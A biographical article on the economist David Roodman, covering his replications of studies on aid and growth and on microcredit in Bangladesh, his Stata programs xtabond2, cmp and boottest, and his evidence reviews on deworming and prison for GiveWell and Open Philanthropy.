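# David Roodman's career: from development economics to Open Philanthropy and a model of long-run growth

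## Foreign aid and economic growth: the first replication and the program xtabond2

David Roodman is a researcher who specialises in rebuilding other people's statistical studies to check whether their results are sound. He trained as a mathematician and has no degree in economics, though many economists use software he wrote. He is a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. People who read about AI are most likely to know him for his 2020 model of world economic growth since 10,000 BCE, which comes up in debates about how fast the economy could grow. Before that, he spent most of his career on foreign aid and poverty, where he developed his way of working.

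Roodman finished a mathematics degree at Harvard in 1990, spent a year at Cambridge, and later worked for nine years at the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group in Washington, where he wrote about deforestation, energy policy and the use of markets to protect the environment. He worked at the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank focused on global poverty, from March 2002 to July 2013, according to a CGD biography. He then worked briefly at the Gates Foundation before becoming a consultant to the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2014 and an employee in 2015, according to Coefficient Giving's *David Roodman*. He later moved to Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell.

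In a farewell post, *I'm Going to Gates* (2013), Roodman recalled three early assignments at CGD. One, on microfinance, eventually became a book. Another was the Commitment to Development Index, which he helped design and manage from its start in 2002. It ranks the world's richest countries by how far their policies on aid, the environment and other matters benefit the five billion people in poorer ones. The third was to help the economist William Easterly re-examine an influential study of foreign aid. That work left him, he wrote, "unwilling to believe (non-randomized) studies until I had rerun and scrutinized them".

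In a podcast interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *If the US put fewer people in prison, would crime go up?*, Roodman said he had never taken a class in economics or statistics. He described working through the aid study with the paper on one side, a textbook on the other and the computer in between.

### The aid study and its reconstruction

The study was *Aid, Policies, and Growth* (2000), by Craig Burnside and David Dollar. They reported that aid raises growth in developing countries with good fiscal, monetary and trade policies and has little effect where policies are poor. The finding implied that donors should send their money to well-run countries. Aid agencies, policymakers and the press quickly took up the idea.

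Burnside and Dollar's evidence came from a regression, a calculation that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. The outcome was growth in income per person, averaged over four-year periods from 1970 to 1993. The factors included aid relative to GDP, an index of policy that combined the budget balance, inflation and openness to trade, and a list of controls such as initial income, political assassinations and the quality of institutions. The term that mattered was aid multiplied by policy:

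growth = b₁ × aid + b₂ × (aid × policy) + other terms + error

In this equation, the effect of one more unit of aid on growth is b₁ + b₂ × policy. Burnside and Dollar's preferred estimates were −0.02 for b₁ and 0.19 for b₂. By these estimates, an extra unit of aid had almost no effect in a country with a policy score of zero, but was associated with about 0.36 percentage points more growth a year in a country with a score of 2.

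A replication rebuilds a published study from its data and methods to check whether the result recurs and whether it survives reasonable changes. In *New Data, New Doubts* (2003), Easterly, Ross Levine and Roodman kept the equation from Burnside and Dollar's aid study and changed only the data. Other critics had added variables or altered the equation, which left them open to the charge that they had searched for a specification that would fail. Easterly, Levine and Roodman returned to the original sources, filled in countries and periods that Burnside and Dollar had lacked, and extended the series to 1997. The dataset grew from 275 observations in 56 countries to 356 observations in 62. On the shared observations, most of the rebuilt variables correlated with the old ones at above 0.95 (the lowest, institutional quality, at 0.90).

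The coefficient on aid × policy then went from 0.19 to −0.15. A negative coefficient would mean that aid works worse where policy is better, but this one does not differ reliably from zero. The results for different subsets of the data, all excluding outliers, show where the change came from. The t-statistic is an estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty, and a value of about 2 is the usual threshold for significance.

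| Data | Countries | Years | Observations | Coefficient on aid × policy | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1970–93 | 270 | 0.19 | 2.61 |
| Rebuilt | Original | 1970–93 | 268 | 0.34 | 2.41 |
| Rebuilt | Original | 1970–97 | 310 | 0.30 | 1.96 |
| Rebuilt | All available | 1970–93 | 291 | −0.08 | −0.65 |
| Rebuilt | All available | 1970–97 | 345 | −0.15 | −1.09 |

The finding returns when the rebuilt data cover the same countries and years, which rules out a simple error on either side, but it disappears when the extra countries are added. Easterly and colleagues also tried using only low-income countries, using instrumental variables, and leaving the outliers in. Of twenty variations on the expanded data, one gave a significant coefficient, which is what chance alone would produce at the 5% level, though the comparison is rough because the twenty overlap heavily.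 They concluded that economists should be less confident that aid raises growth where policies are good, but they did not argue that aid is ineffective.

The *American Economic Review* published the comment in June 2004 with a reply by Burnside and Dollar (2004), which has the same title as the original paper, *Aid, Policies, and Growth*. They conceded "a significant challenge" and traced it to eight added countries: Burkina Faso, Congo, Iran, Jordan, Mali, Myanmar, Papua New Guinea and Uganda. They count 51 countries in their original sample, while the comment counts 56. Jordan and Papua New Guinea had grown badly for some years despite aid and fairly good policies, and Uganda had grown well with a low value of aid times policy. They noted that the extra years hardly mattered, and the table supports this.

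The reply explains well why the result disappeared, but it is less convincing as a defence of the result. If about 25 observations from eight countries can remove a result, it was never a safe guide to where aid should go. The reply's own tables also show how much the original result depended on leaving out five outliers. With all 275 observations included and no term for the square of aid, the coefficient was 0.013, indistinguishable from zero.

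Burnside and Dollar still thought policy mattered, partly because of case studies and partly because of a new analysis of the rebuilt data. They sorted observations into nine groups by aid and policy, after removing what the control variables could explain, and found the fastest growth where both were high. But among good-policy countries, those with a lot of aid grew only 0.66 percentage points faster than those with less, and the difference was not statistically significant. The link between good policy and growth was significant, but Easterly and colleagues' regressions also contain that link, and the dispute was about what aid adds.

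Later data did not settle the question. Roodman and his co-authors had been able to reproduce the 2000 result for the original countries and years, but *Aid, Policies, and Growth: Why So Much Confusion*, an article in *Contemporary Economic Policy*, overturned it with newer data for those same countries and years. A longer sample, from 1962 to 2013, gave weak evidence for Burnside and Dollar's claim, and the years after the Cold War gave some evidence that aid can lower growth however good a country's policies are.

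By then Roodman had extended the exercise to more papers. Economists had proposed several rival accounts of when aid works: in countries with good policies, in countries facing difficult economic conditions, mainly outside the tropics, or everywhere but with diminishing returns. In *The Anarchy of Numbers* (2005; final version published in the *World Bank Economic Review* in 2007), Roodman applied 14 tests to seven important papers of this kind. Anyone can break a regression by trying enough changes, so he drew the tests mainly from differences among the seven papers. Each paper's results therefore had to hold under choices that other respected economists had made. The results of all seven proved fragile, above all when the sample grew.

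### Why a country's past biases the regression

A result can be robust without showing causation. In *Through the Looking Glass, and What OLS Found There*, Roodman (2008) argued that the main link between aid and growth runs from growth to aid. Researchers measure aid as a share of the recipient's GDP, so the share falls when GDP rises. A regression will pick up this negative correlation whether or not aid affects growth.

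The standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the cause under study. In the usual procedure, two-stage least squares, the researcher first uses the instrument to predict the suspect factor, such as aid, and then relates growth to the predicted part alone. If the instrument is sound, growth does not influence the predicted part. Sound instruments for aid are scarce, so economists turned to methods that build instruments from the data they already have.

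Those methods also deal with a second difficulty. A country's income today depends on its income a few years ago, so growth regressions usually include past income among the explanatory factors. In its simplest form the relation is

yₜ = a × yₜ₋₁ + f + eₜ

Here y is the outcome (income, for instance), f is whatever is permanently different about a country, such as its geography, and e is that period's shock. Economists call f a fixed effect. They seldom observe it, so an ordinary regression leaves it in the error term. But f also affected y in the previous period, so past income is correlated with the error, and the estimate of a comes out too high because it includes some of the effect of f.

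*How to do xtabond2* (Roodman 2009) illustrates this with a well-known dataset on employment at 140 British firms from 1976 to 1984. An ordinary regression puts *a* at 1.045, which would mean that employment moves away from its equilibrium at an accelerating pace. To correct for this, one can measure each firm against its own average, which gives 0.733. That estimate is too low, because the average contains every year's shock and so makes past employment and the error negatively correlated. The bias shrinks only slowly as more years are added; simulations that Roodman cites still found an error of 20% with 30 periods. A believable estimate should lie near the range between the two, and probably below 1.

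### Difference GMM and system GMM

The program xtabond2 runs two estimators that aim for that range. They are the work of other econometricians, from the late 1980s and the 1990s. The first, difference GMM, starts by subtracting each period's equation from the next one:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = a × (yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂) + (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

The fixed effect has cancelled out, but a problem remains because yₜ₋₁ contains the shock eₜ₋₁, which is also in the new error. The earlier value yₜ₋₂ can serve as an instrument because it helps to predict the change from yₜ₋₂ to yₜ₋₁ and predates both shocks in the error. This works only if shocks do not carry over from one period to the next, which xtabond2 tests automatically.

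Values from three or more periods back also qualify as instruments, and the difference generalised method of moments (difference GMM) uses all of them. There are now more instruments than unknowns, so no estimate of *a* can make every instrument exactly uncorrelated with the error. The method finds the estimate that comes closest overall and, in its two-step form, gives less weight to instruments whose correlations are estimated less precisely. For the British firms this yields 0.686, a little too low. When Roodman stops assuming that employment doesn't affect wages and capital, and instruments them the same way, the estimate rises to 0.818.

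Difference GMM does badly when a series changes slowly, as national income does, because past levels then predict future changes poorly. System GMM estimates the original equation together with the differenced one and uses past changes as instruments for levels. In a slightly simpler model of the firms, it gives an estimate of 0.936, and the standard error drops from 0.086 to 0.027.

The gain in precision from system GMM depends on past changes being uncorrelated with the fixed effects, an assumption many users overlook. In *A Note on the Theme of Too Many Instruments*, Roodman (2007) simulates two cases, each with one individual approaching a long-run level of 1 and another approaching 4. If both start from zero, the one with the larger fixed effect has further to go and grows faster, so past growth is correlated with the fixed effect and the instrument is invalid. If each starts one unit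 below its own long-run level, they grow at about the same pace and the instrument is valid. The first case is easy to imagine for countries in 1960 or 1970. The effect of a bad starting position lasts longest in slow-moving series, which are the reason to use system GMM.

Stata, a commercial statistics package that many economists use, had offered difference GMM since December 2000. Roodman announced xtabond2 on 26 November 2003, according to the chronology in Kripfganz's *xtdpdgmm*. The program gave Stata users system GMM and a correction for standard errors that had been far too small. Stata's developer added many of the same features to its own commands in 2007.

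### Too many instruments

The problem is how quickly the number of instruments grows. With ten periods and the past outcome as the only variable to instrument, period 3 has one usable earlier value, period 4 has two, and so on up to eight in period 10. Difference GMM treats each combination of period and earlier value as a separate instrument, so the total is 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36. For T periods the formula is (T − 2)(T − 1)/2, so 15 periods give 91. Each additional variable that a researcher instruments this way adds a similar number.

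An option in xtabond2 collapses the set of instruments, making only one for each distance in time. With ten periods, this produces 8 instruments instead of 36, one for each distance from two to nine periods back. Roodman devised the option independently and later found that a few other researchers had done the same before him.

Roodman explains that having too many instruments does harm in two ways. The first is overfitting. If there were as many instruments as observations, the first stage would predict the suspect variable perfectly, including its contamination, and the second stage would repeat the biased ordinary regression. A smaller surplus moves the estimate part of the way toward that biased result. In one simulation by the econometrician Frank Windmeijer, cutting the number of instruments from 28 to 13 reduced the average bias by 40%.

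Using too many instruments also weakens the Hansen test, which researchers usually rely on to defend them. The test checks whether the instruments, taken together, are uncorrelated with the error, and a low p-value suggests that they are not. But the test has to estimate how the instruments' correlations with the error vary and move together, which takes 36 separate quantities for 8 instruments and 666 for 36 instruments. A modest dataset doesn't contain enough information to estimate so many. In practice, the conditions that the data violate most tend to get the least weight, which makes the fit look better than it is. In simulations with 100 individuals, 15 periods and 91 instruments, the test never rejected the instruments at the usual thresholds, though a sound test would wrongly reject valid instruments 5% or 10% of the time. In Roodman's own simulations, which used deliberately invalid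 instruments, the average p-value at 20 periods was 1.000 with the full set of instruments and 0.017 with the smallest set.

To show that this happens outside simulations, Roodman re-ran two prominent studies from 2000. In one, Kristin Forbes had found that higher income inequality leads to faster growth in the following years. Roodman's reconstruction had 80 instruments for 138 observations and a Hansen p-value of 1.00. When he reduced the number of instruments to 30, the effect of inequality was no longer statistically significant. Its estimated size hardly changed, however, and using fewer instruments always reduces precision somewhat, so the exercise removed the support for Forbes's claim without showing the claim to be false. Roodman notes that the new results also do not support the view that inequality slows growth.

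In the other, more damaging case, Levine, by then Roodman's co-author on the aid comment, had concluded with Norman Loayza and Thorsten Beck that financial development causes growth. Their preferred regression had 75 instruments for 77 countries. A test of whether the instruments built from past growth were valid gave a p-value of 0.97. After Roodman collapsed the full set to 19 instruments, the p-value was 0.001. Private credit still had a significant effect in the collapsed version, but not after he dropped the instruments that system GMM adds. He thought finance and growth were correlated, but that causation was unproven.

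Roodman had written one of the packages that made such results easy to produce, and he said of this, "I feel partly responsible." He recommended that researchers report the number of instruments, cut it severely to see whether the result survives, and treat a Hansen p-value as high as 0.25 as a reason for worry. xtabond2 warns users when instruments outnumber the individuals in the panel, a limit Roodman considers generous.

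Both the tool and the warning spread widely. EconPapers' *Details about David Malin Roodman* listed 4,241 citations for the xtabond2 article in February 2026 and 3,196 for the note on too many instruments, compared with 320 for the aid comment and 160 for *The Anarchy of Numbers*. Kripfganz's *GMM estimation of dynamic panel models* (2026), a set of slides for a Stata meeting, still gives the formula for the number of instruments and cites Roodman on the consequences of ignoring it.

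## Microcredit in Bangladesh and the book "Due Diligence"

Microcredit means very small loans to poor people, usually without collateral and often through groups of borrowers. Muhammad Yunus, who founded the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh and shared a Nobel Peace Prize with it, used to say that 5 percent of its borrowers left poverty every year. *The Impact of Microcredit on the Poor in Bangladesh* (Roodman and Morduch, 2009) traced the figure to a book by Shahidur Khandker of the World Bank, who had extrapolated it from a study he wrote with Mark Pitt of Brown University. Roodman spent about six years examining that study with Jonathan Morduch, an economist at New York University, and his doubts about it recur throughout *Due Diligence*, the book he was writing at the same time.

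### The 1998 study and its natural experiment

In *The Impact of Group-Based Credit Programs on Poor Households in Bangladesh* (1998), Pitt and Khandker estimated that a household's yearly spending rose by 18 taka for every 100 taka lent to women and by 11 taka for every 100 lent to men. Surveyors had visited 1,798 households in 87 villages three times in 1991 and 1992, once after each main rice season. The loans came from Grameen, BRAC (a large non-governmental organisation) and a government rural development board. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Longest-running microfinance impact debate lives on* describes the work as the most rigorous attempt to measure microfinance's impact before the randomised trials.

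The effect of loans is hard to measure because borrowers choose to borrow. If better-off families are more likely to take a loan, borrowers will look richer even where the loans do nothing. Pitt and Khandker addressed this problem with a natural experiment, in which a rule treats similar people differently, much as a trial would. Officially, only households with half an acre of land or less could borrow. In a 2011 post for the Center for Global Development, *A Somewhat Less Provisional Analysis of Pitt & Khandker*, Roodman described the intuition that families with 0.49 acres and families with 0.51 should be basically the same, except that the first can get credit.

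In practice the study included households with up to five acres, so it compared the gap between eligible and ineligible households in villages with lending groups with the same gap in the 15 villages without any. Lending groups were single-sex, and some villages had only a men's group or only a women's group, which gave Pitt and Khandker a way to separate the effects of lending to men from those of lending to women.

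### What cmp does

Few people could check the result, because no standard program fitted the model behind it. Morduch tried in 1998, using simpler methods. He recalled on the Financial Access Initiative's site that he wanted the number for a cost-benefit analysis and expected a quick job, but his results were far from the published estimates. Pitt wrote a rebuttal in 1999. Neither paper appeared in a journal, and the dispute went no further until Roodman wrote the program cmp.

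This Stata program's name stands for "conditional mixed process". The process is mixed because the equations can be of different kinds: household spending can take almost any value, borrowing cannot fall below a floor, and a child either is or isn't enrolled in school. It is conditional because the set of equations can change between observations. For example, a household in a village without a women's group has no equation for women's borrowing.

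cmp fits all the equations together by maximum likelihood, which means that it searches for the values under which the observed data would have been most probable. It also estimates how far the unexplained part of borrowing moves with the unexplained part of spending. Suppose families that borrow more than the model predicts would have been poorer than average anyway. A plain comparison then understates what loans do for them, and the model corrects the effect upwards. If they would have been richer anyway, it corrects downwards.

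### The wrong sign, and Pitt's correction

When Roodman and Morduch first ran the model in 2009, they found that lending to women was associated with lower household spending. They did not conclude that the lending did harm, because their tests suggested that the method had failed to separate cause from effect and that neither a positive nor a negative result could be trusted. In April 2010, Roodman told a committee of the US Congress that the original study "does not stack up".

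In *Response to Roodman and Morduch's "The Impact of Microcredit on the Poor in Bangladesh"* (2011), Pitt found two mistakes. The first was that Roodman and Morduch had left out a variable marking whether a household was eligible for credit and included another that did not belong. The second was in how they handled households that borrowed nothing. The model uses the logarithm of borrowing, which is undefined at zero, so these households need a substitute value. Pitt and Khandker had used 1 taka. Roodman and Morduch used 1,000, the smallest loan total in the data, which treated non-borrowers as if they had taken loans of that size. In Pitt's tests on artificial data with a true effect of 1, cmp, used this way, gave an average estimate of 2.72. With both mistakes corrected, cmp reproduced Pitt and Khandker's 1998 result.

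Within days, Roodman (2011), in *Response to Pitt's Response to Roodman and Morduch's Replication of…, etc*, conceded that the variable was missing and called the mistake "essentially mine". The original article had listed that variable but had not documented the choice of 1 taka. Roodman also argued that the episode vindicated open research, since Pitt could find the errors only because the replicators had posted their data and code. Pitt and Khandker's complete dataset became public only in 2011, thirteen years after publication, and their code is reportedly lost.

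He added that the better match strengthened the main conclusion, which had always concerned causation. The 2009 paper supports him on that point. But its abstract also reported the opposite sign, with a promise to "end the impasse", and Morduch repeated the finding in a handbook chapter. This incorrect finding was the best-known fact about the replication for almost two years.

### What survived the corrected match

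The final version, Roodman and Morduch's *The Impact of Microcredit on the Poor in Bangladesh* (2014), closely matches the original. For Grameen loans to women, its coefficient is 0.0425, compared with 0.0432 in the original. Either figure means that 1% more borrowing goes with about 0.04% more spending. Once the model ran as its designers intended, Roodman and Morduch could examine what its results depended on.

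They first looked for the half-acre rule in the data and could not find it. Borrowing does not drop at half an acre, and 203 of the 905 borrowing households had owned more than that before they borrowed. Pitt and Khandker had counted all 203 as eligible, so their measure of eligibility depended partly on actual borrowing. In April 2011 Roodman had reported that a strict half-acre rule made the result vanish. In the 2014 article, keeping the over-the-limit borrowers in the borrowing equations reverses this, and a strict rule makes the estimated effect of lending to women slightly stronger.

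The stand-in for zero was a bigger problem for the headline number. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 taka to 1,000 counts the same as going from 1,000 to a million, though no household in the data had borrowed more than 58,800. Most of the variation in measured borrowing is therefore the gap between borrowers and non-borrowers, and the size of that gap depends on the arbitrary choice of 1 taka to represent zero. If Pitt and Khandker had chosen 10 taka or a tenth of a taka, they would have estimated a different effect. The data might still be usable for testing whether becoming a borrower helps, but they give no basis for the estimate of 18 taka per 100.

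### Two peaks

Roodman and Morduch reported the most serious problem in their December 2011 revision: the likelihood has two peaks. The sketch below (not to scale) shows how well different values of the effect of Grameen loans to women fit the data, with higher points indicating a better fit.

```
                                 −6,541
            −6,548                .-.
              .-.                /   \
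             /   \              /     \
            /     '------------'       \
           /                            \
         ------+-----+-------------+-------
            −0.018   0           0.043
```

The right-hand peak is the published result, in which microcredit reduces poverty. At the left-hand peak, microcredit slightly increases poverty. The two peaks also imply different things about who borrows. At the right-hand peak, the unexplained parts of women's borrowing and household spending are negatively correlated (−0.47), as if the keenest borrowers would otherwise have been poor. At the left-hand peak, the correlation is positive (0.32), as if borrowers would have done well anyway, so their success is not attributed to the loans. The data do not clearly show which explanation is right.

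Maximum likelihood picks the higher peak, and a gap of 7 in the log likelihood means that the data are about 1,100 times more probable at that peak than at the lower one. But that ratio depends on the model's assumption that unexplained differences in spending follow a bell curve, which is false because the data contain too many very high spenders.

A single hill would make this less worrying, because small changes in the data would move the estimate only a little. With two hills of similar height, a small change can lift one above the other, and the estimate jumps across zero. The usual margin of error misses this, since it is worked out from the shape of the hill on which the estimate happens to stand. To see how often the jump occurs, Roodman and Morduch drew 1,000 new samples by picking villages at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and estimated the effect in each.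 It came out below zero 37% of the time. (An earlier version of the exercise had given 65%, which Roodman traced to a bug in his own code.)

They then removed the 16 observations with the highest spending, out of 5,218, and the two peaks merged into one near zero. Those 16 observations came from 14 households. Simpler linear methods, which do not assume a bell curve, never gave an effect distinguishable from zero either.

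### Pitt and Khandker's answer

Pitt and Khandker (2012), in *Replicating replication*, maintained that their results "hold up extremely well". They argued that a likelihood can have several peaks without harm, provided the highest one converges on the true value as the sample grows, and they produced two peaks in simulated data to show that this was normal. Roodman agreed with the theory but replied in a post for the Center for Global Development, *Perennial Pitt & Khandker* (2012), that the resampling had shown the *estimate* to be unstable, which is a separate issue from the shape of the likelihood in one sample. He also found that the simulations set average borrowing at zero even among borrowers, and that the second peak disappeared when he made the simulations resemble the real study. He had blamed weak instruments for the instability, but new regressions prompted by the exchange showed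 that the instruments were strong across the full sample. He then argued more narrowly that they were weak only in villages where both sexes could borrow.

Pitt (2014) had a better argument about the outliers in *Re-Re-Reply to "The Impact of Microcredit on the Poor in Bangladesh"*. Most of the 16 outliers, 86% by weight, came from households with no access to microcredit. For these households the model is effectively an ordinary regression, which does not need a bell curve, so their high spending could not cause the bias that Roodman and Morduch described. When Pitt removed the 16 highest spenders among those who could borrow, the effect fell only from 0.044 to 0.043. He also objected to trimming only one end of the distribution. When he trimmed both ends, he found positive effects, though mostly by switching to ordinary regression whenever a test failed to detect self-selection.

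Pitt's point weakens the explanation for why the result is fragile more than the evidence that it is fragile. An estimate of how loans affect poor women should not depend on the spending of a few prosperous families, most of whom could not borrow. The switch to ordinary regression is not reassuring either, because a test can easily miss self-selection, which the original design was meant to avoid. Pitt also showed that the result holds without the half-acre rule, with an effect about 25% larger, but dropping the rule removes the natural experiment that had made the study better than its predecessors.

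In 2014, Roodman and Morduch concluded only that the data cannot answer the question, and that a lack of evidence for an effect is not evidence against one. Roodman had gone further in 2013, writing for a wider audience in the Financial Access Initiative's *A milestone in the great debate over a microcredit impact study*. One of his lessons there was that microcredit "shouldn't be expected to reduce poverty on average". He was relying on the randomised trials, since one contested study could not support that claim.

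### A book written in public

In February 2009 Roodman started the Microfinance Open Book Blog, where he posted draft chapters and worked through questions as they arose. Its most widely read post, from October 2009, was about Kiva, a website where people choose a borrower by photograph and story and lend them a small sum. Roodman explained that the borrower had usually already received the loan from a local microfinance lender, which then used the money from Kiva to replenish its own funds. He thought the arrangement was sensible because it spared borrowers a wait, but the site gave a different impression. Kiva's managers responded publicly, changed the wording on the home page and explained the flow of money more plainly.

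In *Due Diligence: An Impertinent Inquiry into Microfinance* (2012), Roodman asks whether microfinance, which includes savings, insurance and money transfers as well as loans, contributes to development in three senses of the word.

The first is escape from poverty. He sets aside most of the older research for the reasons that undermined the Bangladesh study and relies on the first randomised trials, in which chance decided who was offered credit. Trials in India and the Philippines had found no rise in household spending. These trials covered two years at most, while the Bangladesh data covered up to five years of borrowing, so a benefit that took longer to appear remained possible.

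Next he asks whether microfinance gives people more control over their lives, a criterion he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. He draws on *Portfolios of the Poor*, by Daryl Collins, Morduch, Stuart Rutherford and Orlanda Ruthven, who tracked the finances of poor households in Bangladesh, India and South Africa for a year. The households' incomes were low and unpredictable, and they constantly borrowed, saved and lent to get by from week to week. A reliable loan can help them do this even if it makes nobody richer. But debt can also trap people, and group lending can lead neighbours to press each other for repayment.

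Microfinance does best on Roodman's last test, building industries. Grameen, BRAC and others became lasting institutions that serve millions of people and compete for their business. This success also explains his main warning, that cheap money from abroad can make lenders grow too fast, as in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh before its repayment crisis of 2010, and gives them little reason to collect deposits. He therefore advised donors and investors to put less into credit and more effort into savings.

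### Later evidence

*Six Randomized Evaluations of Microcredit* (2015), by Abhijit Banerjee, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, summarised trials in Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. Roodman had already used the Indian trial in his book. Access to loans led some people to start or expand businesses and gave households more choice in how they managed money, but there was little sign of higher average income. Rachael Meager's *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2019) pooled the six trials with the Philippine one and found small and uncertain average effects. This is close to what Roodman had concluded from the first few of these trials.

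A later study, *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit* (2021) by Emily Breza and Cynthia Kinnan, complicates his verdict. It examined what happened when the Andhra Pradesh crisis made lenders cut back across India. Wages fell in the districts that lost the most credit. Microcredit may therefore support demand for labour and so help people who never borrow, an effect that a trial comparing neighbours can miss.

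The advice on savings has held up less well than the verdict on credit. In an early trial in Kenya, market women who received accounts saved more and invested more in their businesses. But when Pascaline Dupas and colleagues offered free basic accounts in Uganda, Malawi and Chile, most people hardly used them, and *Banking the Unbanked?* (2018) reported no detectable overall gain in savings or welfare.

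## Evidence reviews for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and the program boottest

After finishing the microfinance book, Roodman had no subject to work on. He thought this was partly because he had spent twenty years in think tanks, away from people who had to make decisions. In 2013 he took a job at the Gates Foundation's Washington office, which lasted six months. "I'm not ashamed to say that I was fired," he told Wiblin and Harris. He had fitted badly into an organisation of about 1,200 people, where colleagues could take a disagreement about facts as something more.

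He started at GiveWell the following year. The job suited him better, and much of his work was for Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving describes his present job as red-teaming research, which means looking for flaws in the studies behind a possible grant. Roodman writes in *Appeal to Me*, a 2025 blog post, that he has sometimes spent months on one key study, checking the code for bugs and working out how he would have done the analysis himself.

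He explained to Wiblin and Harris why a funder might pay for this. A journal's reviewers may each spend a few hours on a paper, time worth perhaps $1,000 to $5,000 in all, while a policy based on the paper can involve billions. Journals can't afford ten times as much review, so the organisations that rely on research may have to pay for it.

Both of his employers have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. Roodman admires its rigour but doesn't count himself a member. He finds the name presumptuous and has worried that the movement has more intelligence than wisdom.

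### Deworming

Deworming charities give pills to every child in a school, perhaps twice a year, in places where parasitic worms are common. Treating everyone is cheaper than testing for worms, and GiveWell believed the side effects were close to zero. Many studies had measured children's height or weight within a year of treatment. But the value of the pills depends far more on their effects over the following decades, and only four or five studies had followed children long enough to measure those.

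GiveWell relied most on an experiment that Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer ran in western Kenya in the late 1990s. Children in dewormed schools attended more, though their test scores did not improve, and later surveys of the same children found higher earnings. Roodman tried hard to find flaws in this result. Miguel and Kremer had sorted their 75 schools by area and number of pupils, then divided them into three groups by counting off in threes rather than by lottery. The first group got pills at once, the second a year later, and the third after the experiment. Counting down a list sorted by size puts the schools in each trio in size order, so the groups could have differed from the start.

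Roodman checked whether the groups of schools in Miguel and Kremer's deworming experiment had differed from the start, and found little sign that they had. He then added his own test using elevation, because worms are less common on higher ground, which floods less. He located the schools and looked up their elevations, which Miguel and Kremer could not have had in mind when they produced their results. He again found little sign of imbalance, and accepted the experiment and its follow-ups.

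Hoyt Bleakley's study of the campaign against hookworm in the American South in the 1910s held up less well under Roodman's review. Bleakley had found that school attendance jumped after the campaign in the areas with the most hookworm, and that babies born there went on to earn more as adults. Although the study was not an experiment, the sudden gains after the campaign were persuasive evidence of its effect, because they should have been gradual if poor counties had simply been catching up with richer ones.

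Roodman and his assistants typed in figures for about a thousand counties from century-old books and combined them with census records. Those records had become much more complete since Bleakley's article appeared in 2007, and for some years Roodman could use the entire census instead of a small sample. Even his closest reconstruction showed no consistent jump, and any remaining sign of one faded when he used the fuller data. The areas with the most hookworm had been catching up since well before the campaign, and their incomes kept catching up well after it. Deworming may still have helped, since a gradual rise could hide a modest benefit, but the evidence no longer suggested that the campaign had caused these areas to catch up.

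The *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which had published Bleakley's article, rejected the replication. Roodman wrote that its four reviewers, one of them Bleakley, had found errors in his work, and that his two main revisions strengthened his doubts. He also replicated a companion study by Bleakley, on malaria eradication in the United States, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, and confirmed most of its results.

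GiveWell's case now rested largely on one experiment in one part of Kenya. Some public health researchers, especially in Britain, thought it crazy to recommend a treatment on that basis when other studies could not distinguish its effect from zero. Roodman replied that a funder has to choose even when the evidence is weak. He suggested starting with a bell curve for what childhood health programmes usually achieve, then combining it with curves for the Kenyan result, centred above zero, and the other studies, centred near zero. He said, as an illustration and not a calculation, that 20% or 30% of the combined curve might lie below zero. Even so, the best estimate would be that the pills do good, and a funder trying to maximise expected benefit should pay for them.

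The argument is valid, but it assumes that the Kenyan curve is in the right place. Roodman's main worry was that it might not be. If researchers had tested ten plausible programmes and deworming was the one that did well by luck, the Kenyan estimate would be too high, and combining it with other evidence would only partly correct it. The leading public health sceptics were not persuaded.

### boottest

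Another deworming study led Roodman to write boottest, his third widely used Stata program after xtabond2 and cmp. Harold Alderman and colleagues had run a randomised trial in Uganda to test whether regular deworming pills made children gain weight, following them for an average of 16.6 months. Kevin Croke later matched the trial to a survey that tested Ugandan children in reading and mathematics in 2010 and 2011. He had scores for about 700 children in 22 parishes, or groups of villages, ten of which had received the pills.

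Seven hundred scores provide much less information than 700 independent ones would, because children in one parish share teachers, harvests and much else that nobody measured. The trial had also treated whole parishes, so Croke was in effect comparing ten parishes with twelve. Researchers usually deal with this by "clustering" the standard errors, which allows for links between children in the same parish and estimates the uncertainty from how much the parishes vary. But the proof that clustering works assumes a large number of clusters. With 22, the estimate of uncertainty is unreliable and tends to be too small, so researchers find "significant" effects more often than they should.

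Croke therefore used the wild cluster bootstrap, a method from Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller that works out from the data how large a result chance alone could produce. It begins by fitting the regression as if the pills had no effect. Each child then has a predicted score and a residual, which is the gap between the actual and the predicted score. The computer next tosses a coin for each parish. On heads it leaves the residuals of all the parish's children alone, and on tails it reverses the sign of every one. Adding the residuals back to the predictions gives a set of artificial scores in which the pills do nothing but children in the same parish still resemble each other. (Tossing a coin for each child would destroy that resemblance and bring back the false precision.)

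The computer runs the regression on the artificial scores, records the t-statistic for the pills, and repeats the whole process, perhaps 999 times. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics that are at least as far from zero as the real one. With 22 parishes there are about 4.2 million patterns of heads and tails, which is plenty. The method can still fail badly when only two or three clusters received the treatment.

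Running a thousand regressions is slow on a large dataset, but most of the work is unnecessary. All the children in a parish flip together, so the program can add up their contribution once and reuse it. Let x be a child's treatment after removing whatever the control variables explain, and e the child's residual. For each parish g, the program multiplies x by e for every child and adds up the results to get a total, s_g. The estimated effect of the pills in any artificial dataset is then

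b* = (v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + … + v₂₂s₂₂) / (sum of x² over all children)

where each v is +1 or −1. A new round needs 22 new signs and a short sum, however many children there are. The standard error also depends only on totals of this kind.

Roodman found the existing Stata programs for the method useful but slow. He writes that in ordinary uses, boottest instantly returns results that used to take as long as fetching a cup of coffee. He explained the program in a 2019 article with the econometricians James MacKinnon, Morten Nielsen and Matthew Webb. EconPapers listed 531 citations for the article in February 2026.

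### Prison and crime

Open Philanthropy was already making grants for criminal justice reform in the United States when Roodman reviewed the evidence on whether imprisoning fewer people would lead to more crime. The review took the equivalent of a year of full-time work. He found 20 or 30 studies and redid the analysis in eight. He chose those eight because they were recent, American and relevant to the growth in prison numbers, and because he could get or reconstruct their data. He found serious problems in about seven, and about four of these changed his reading of the evidence.

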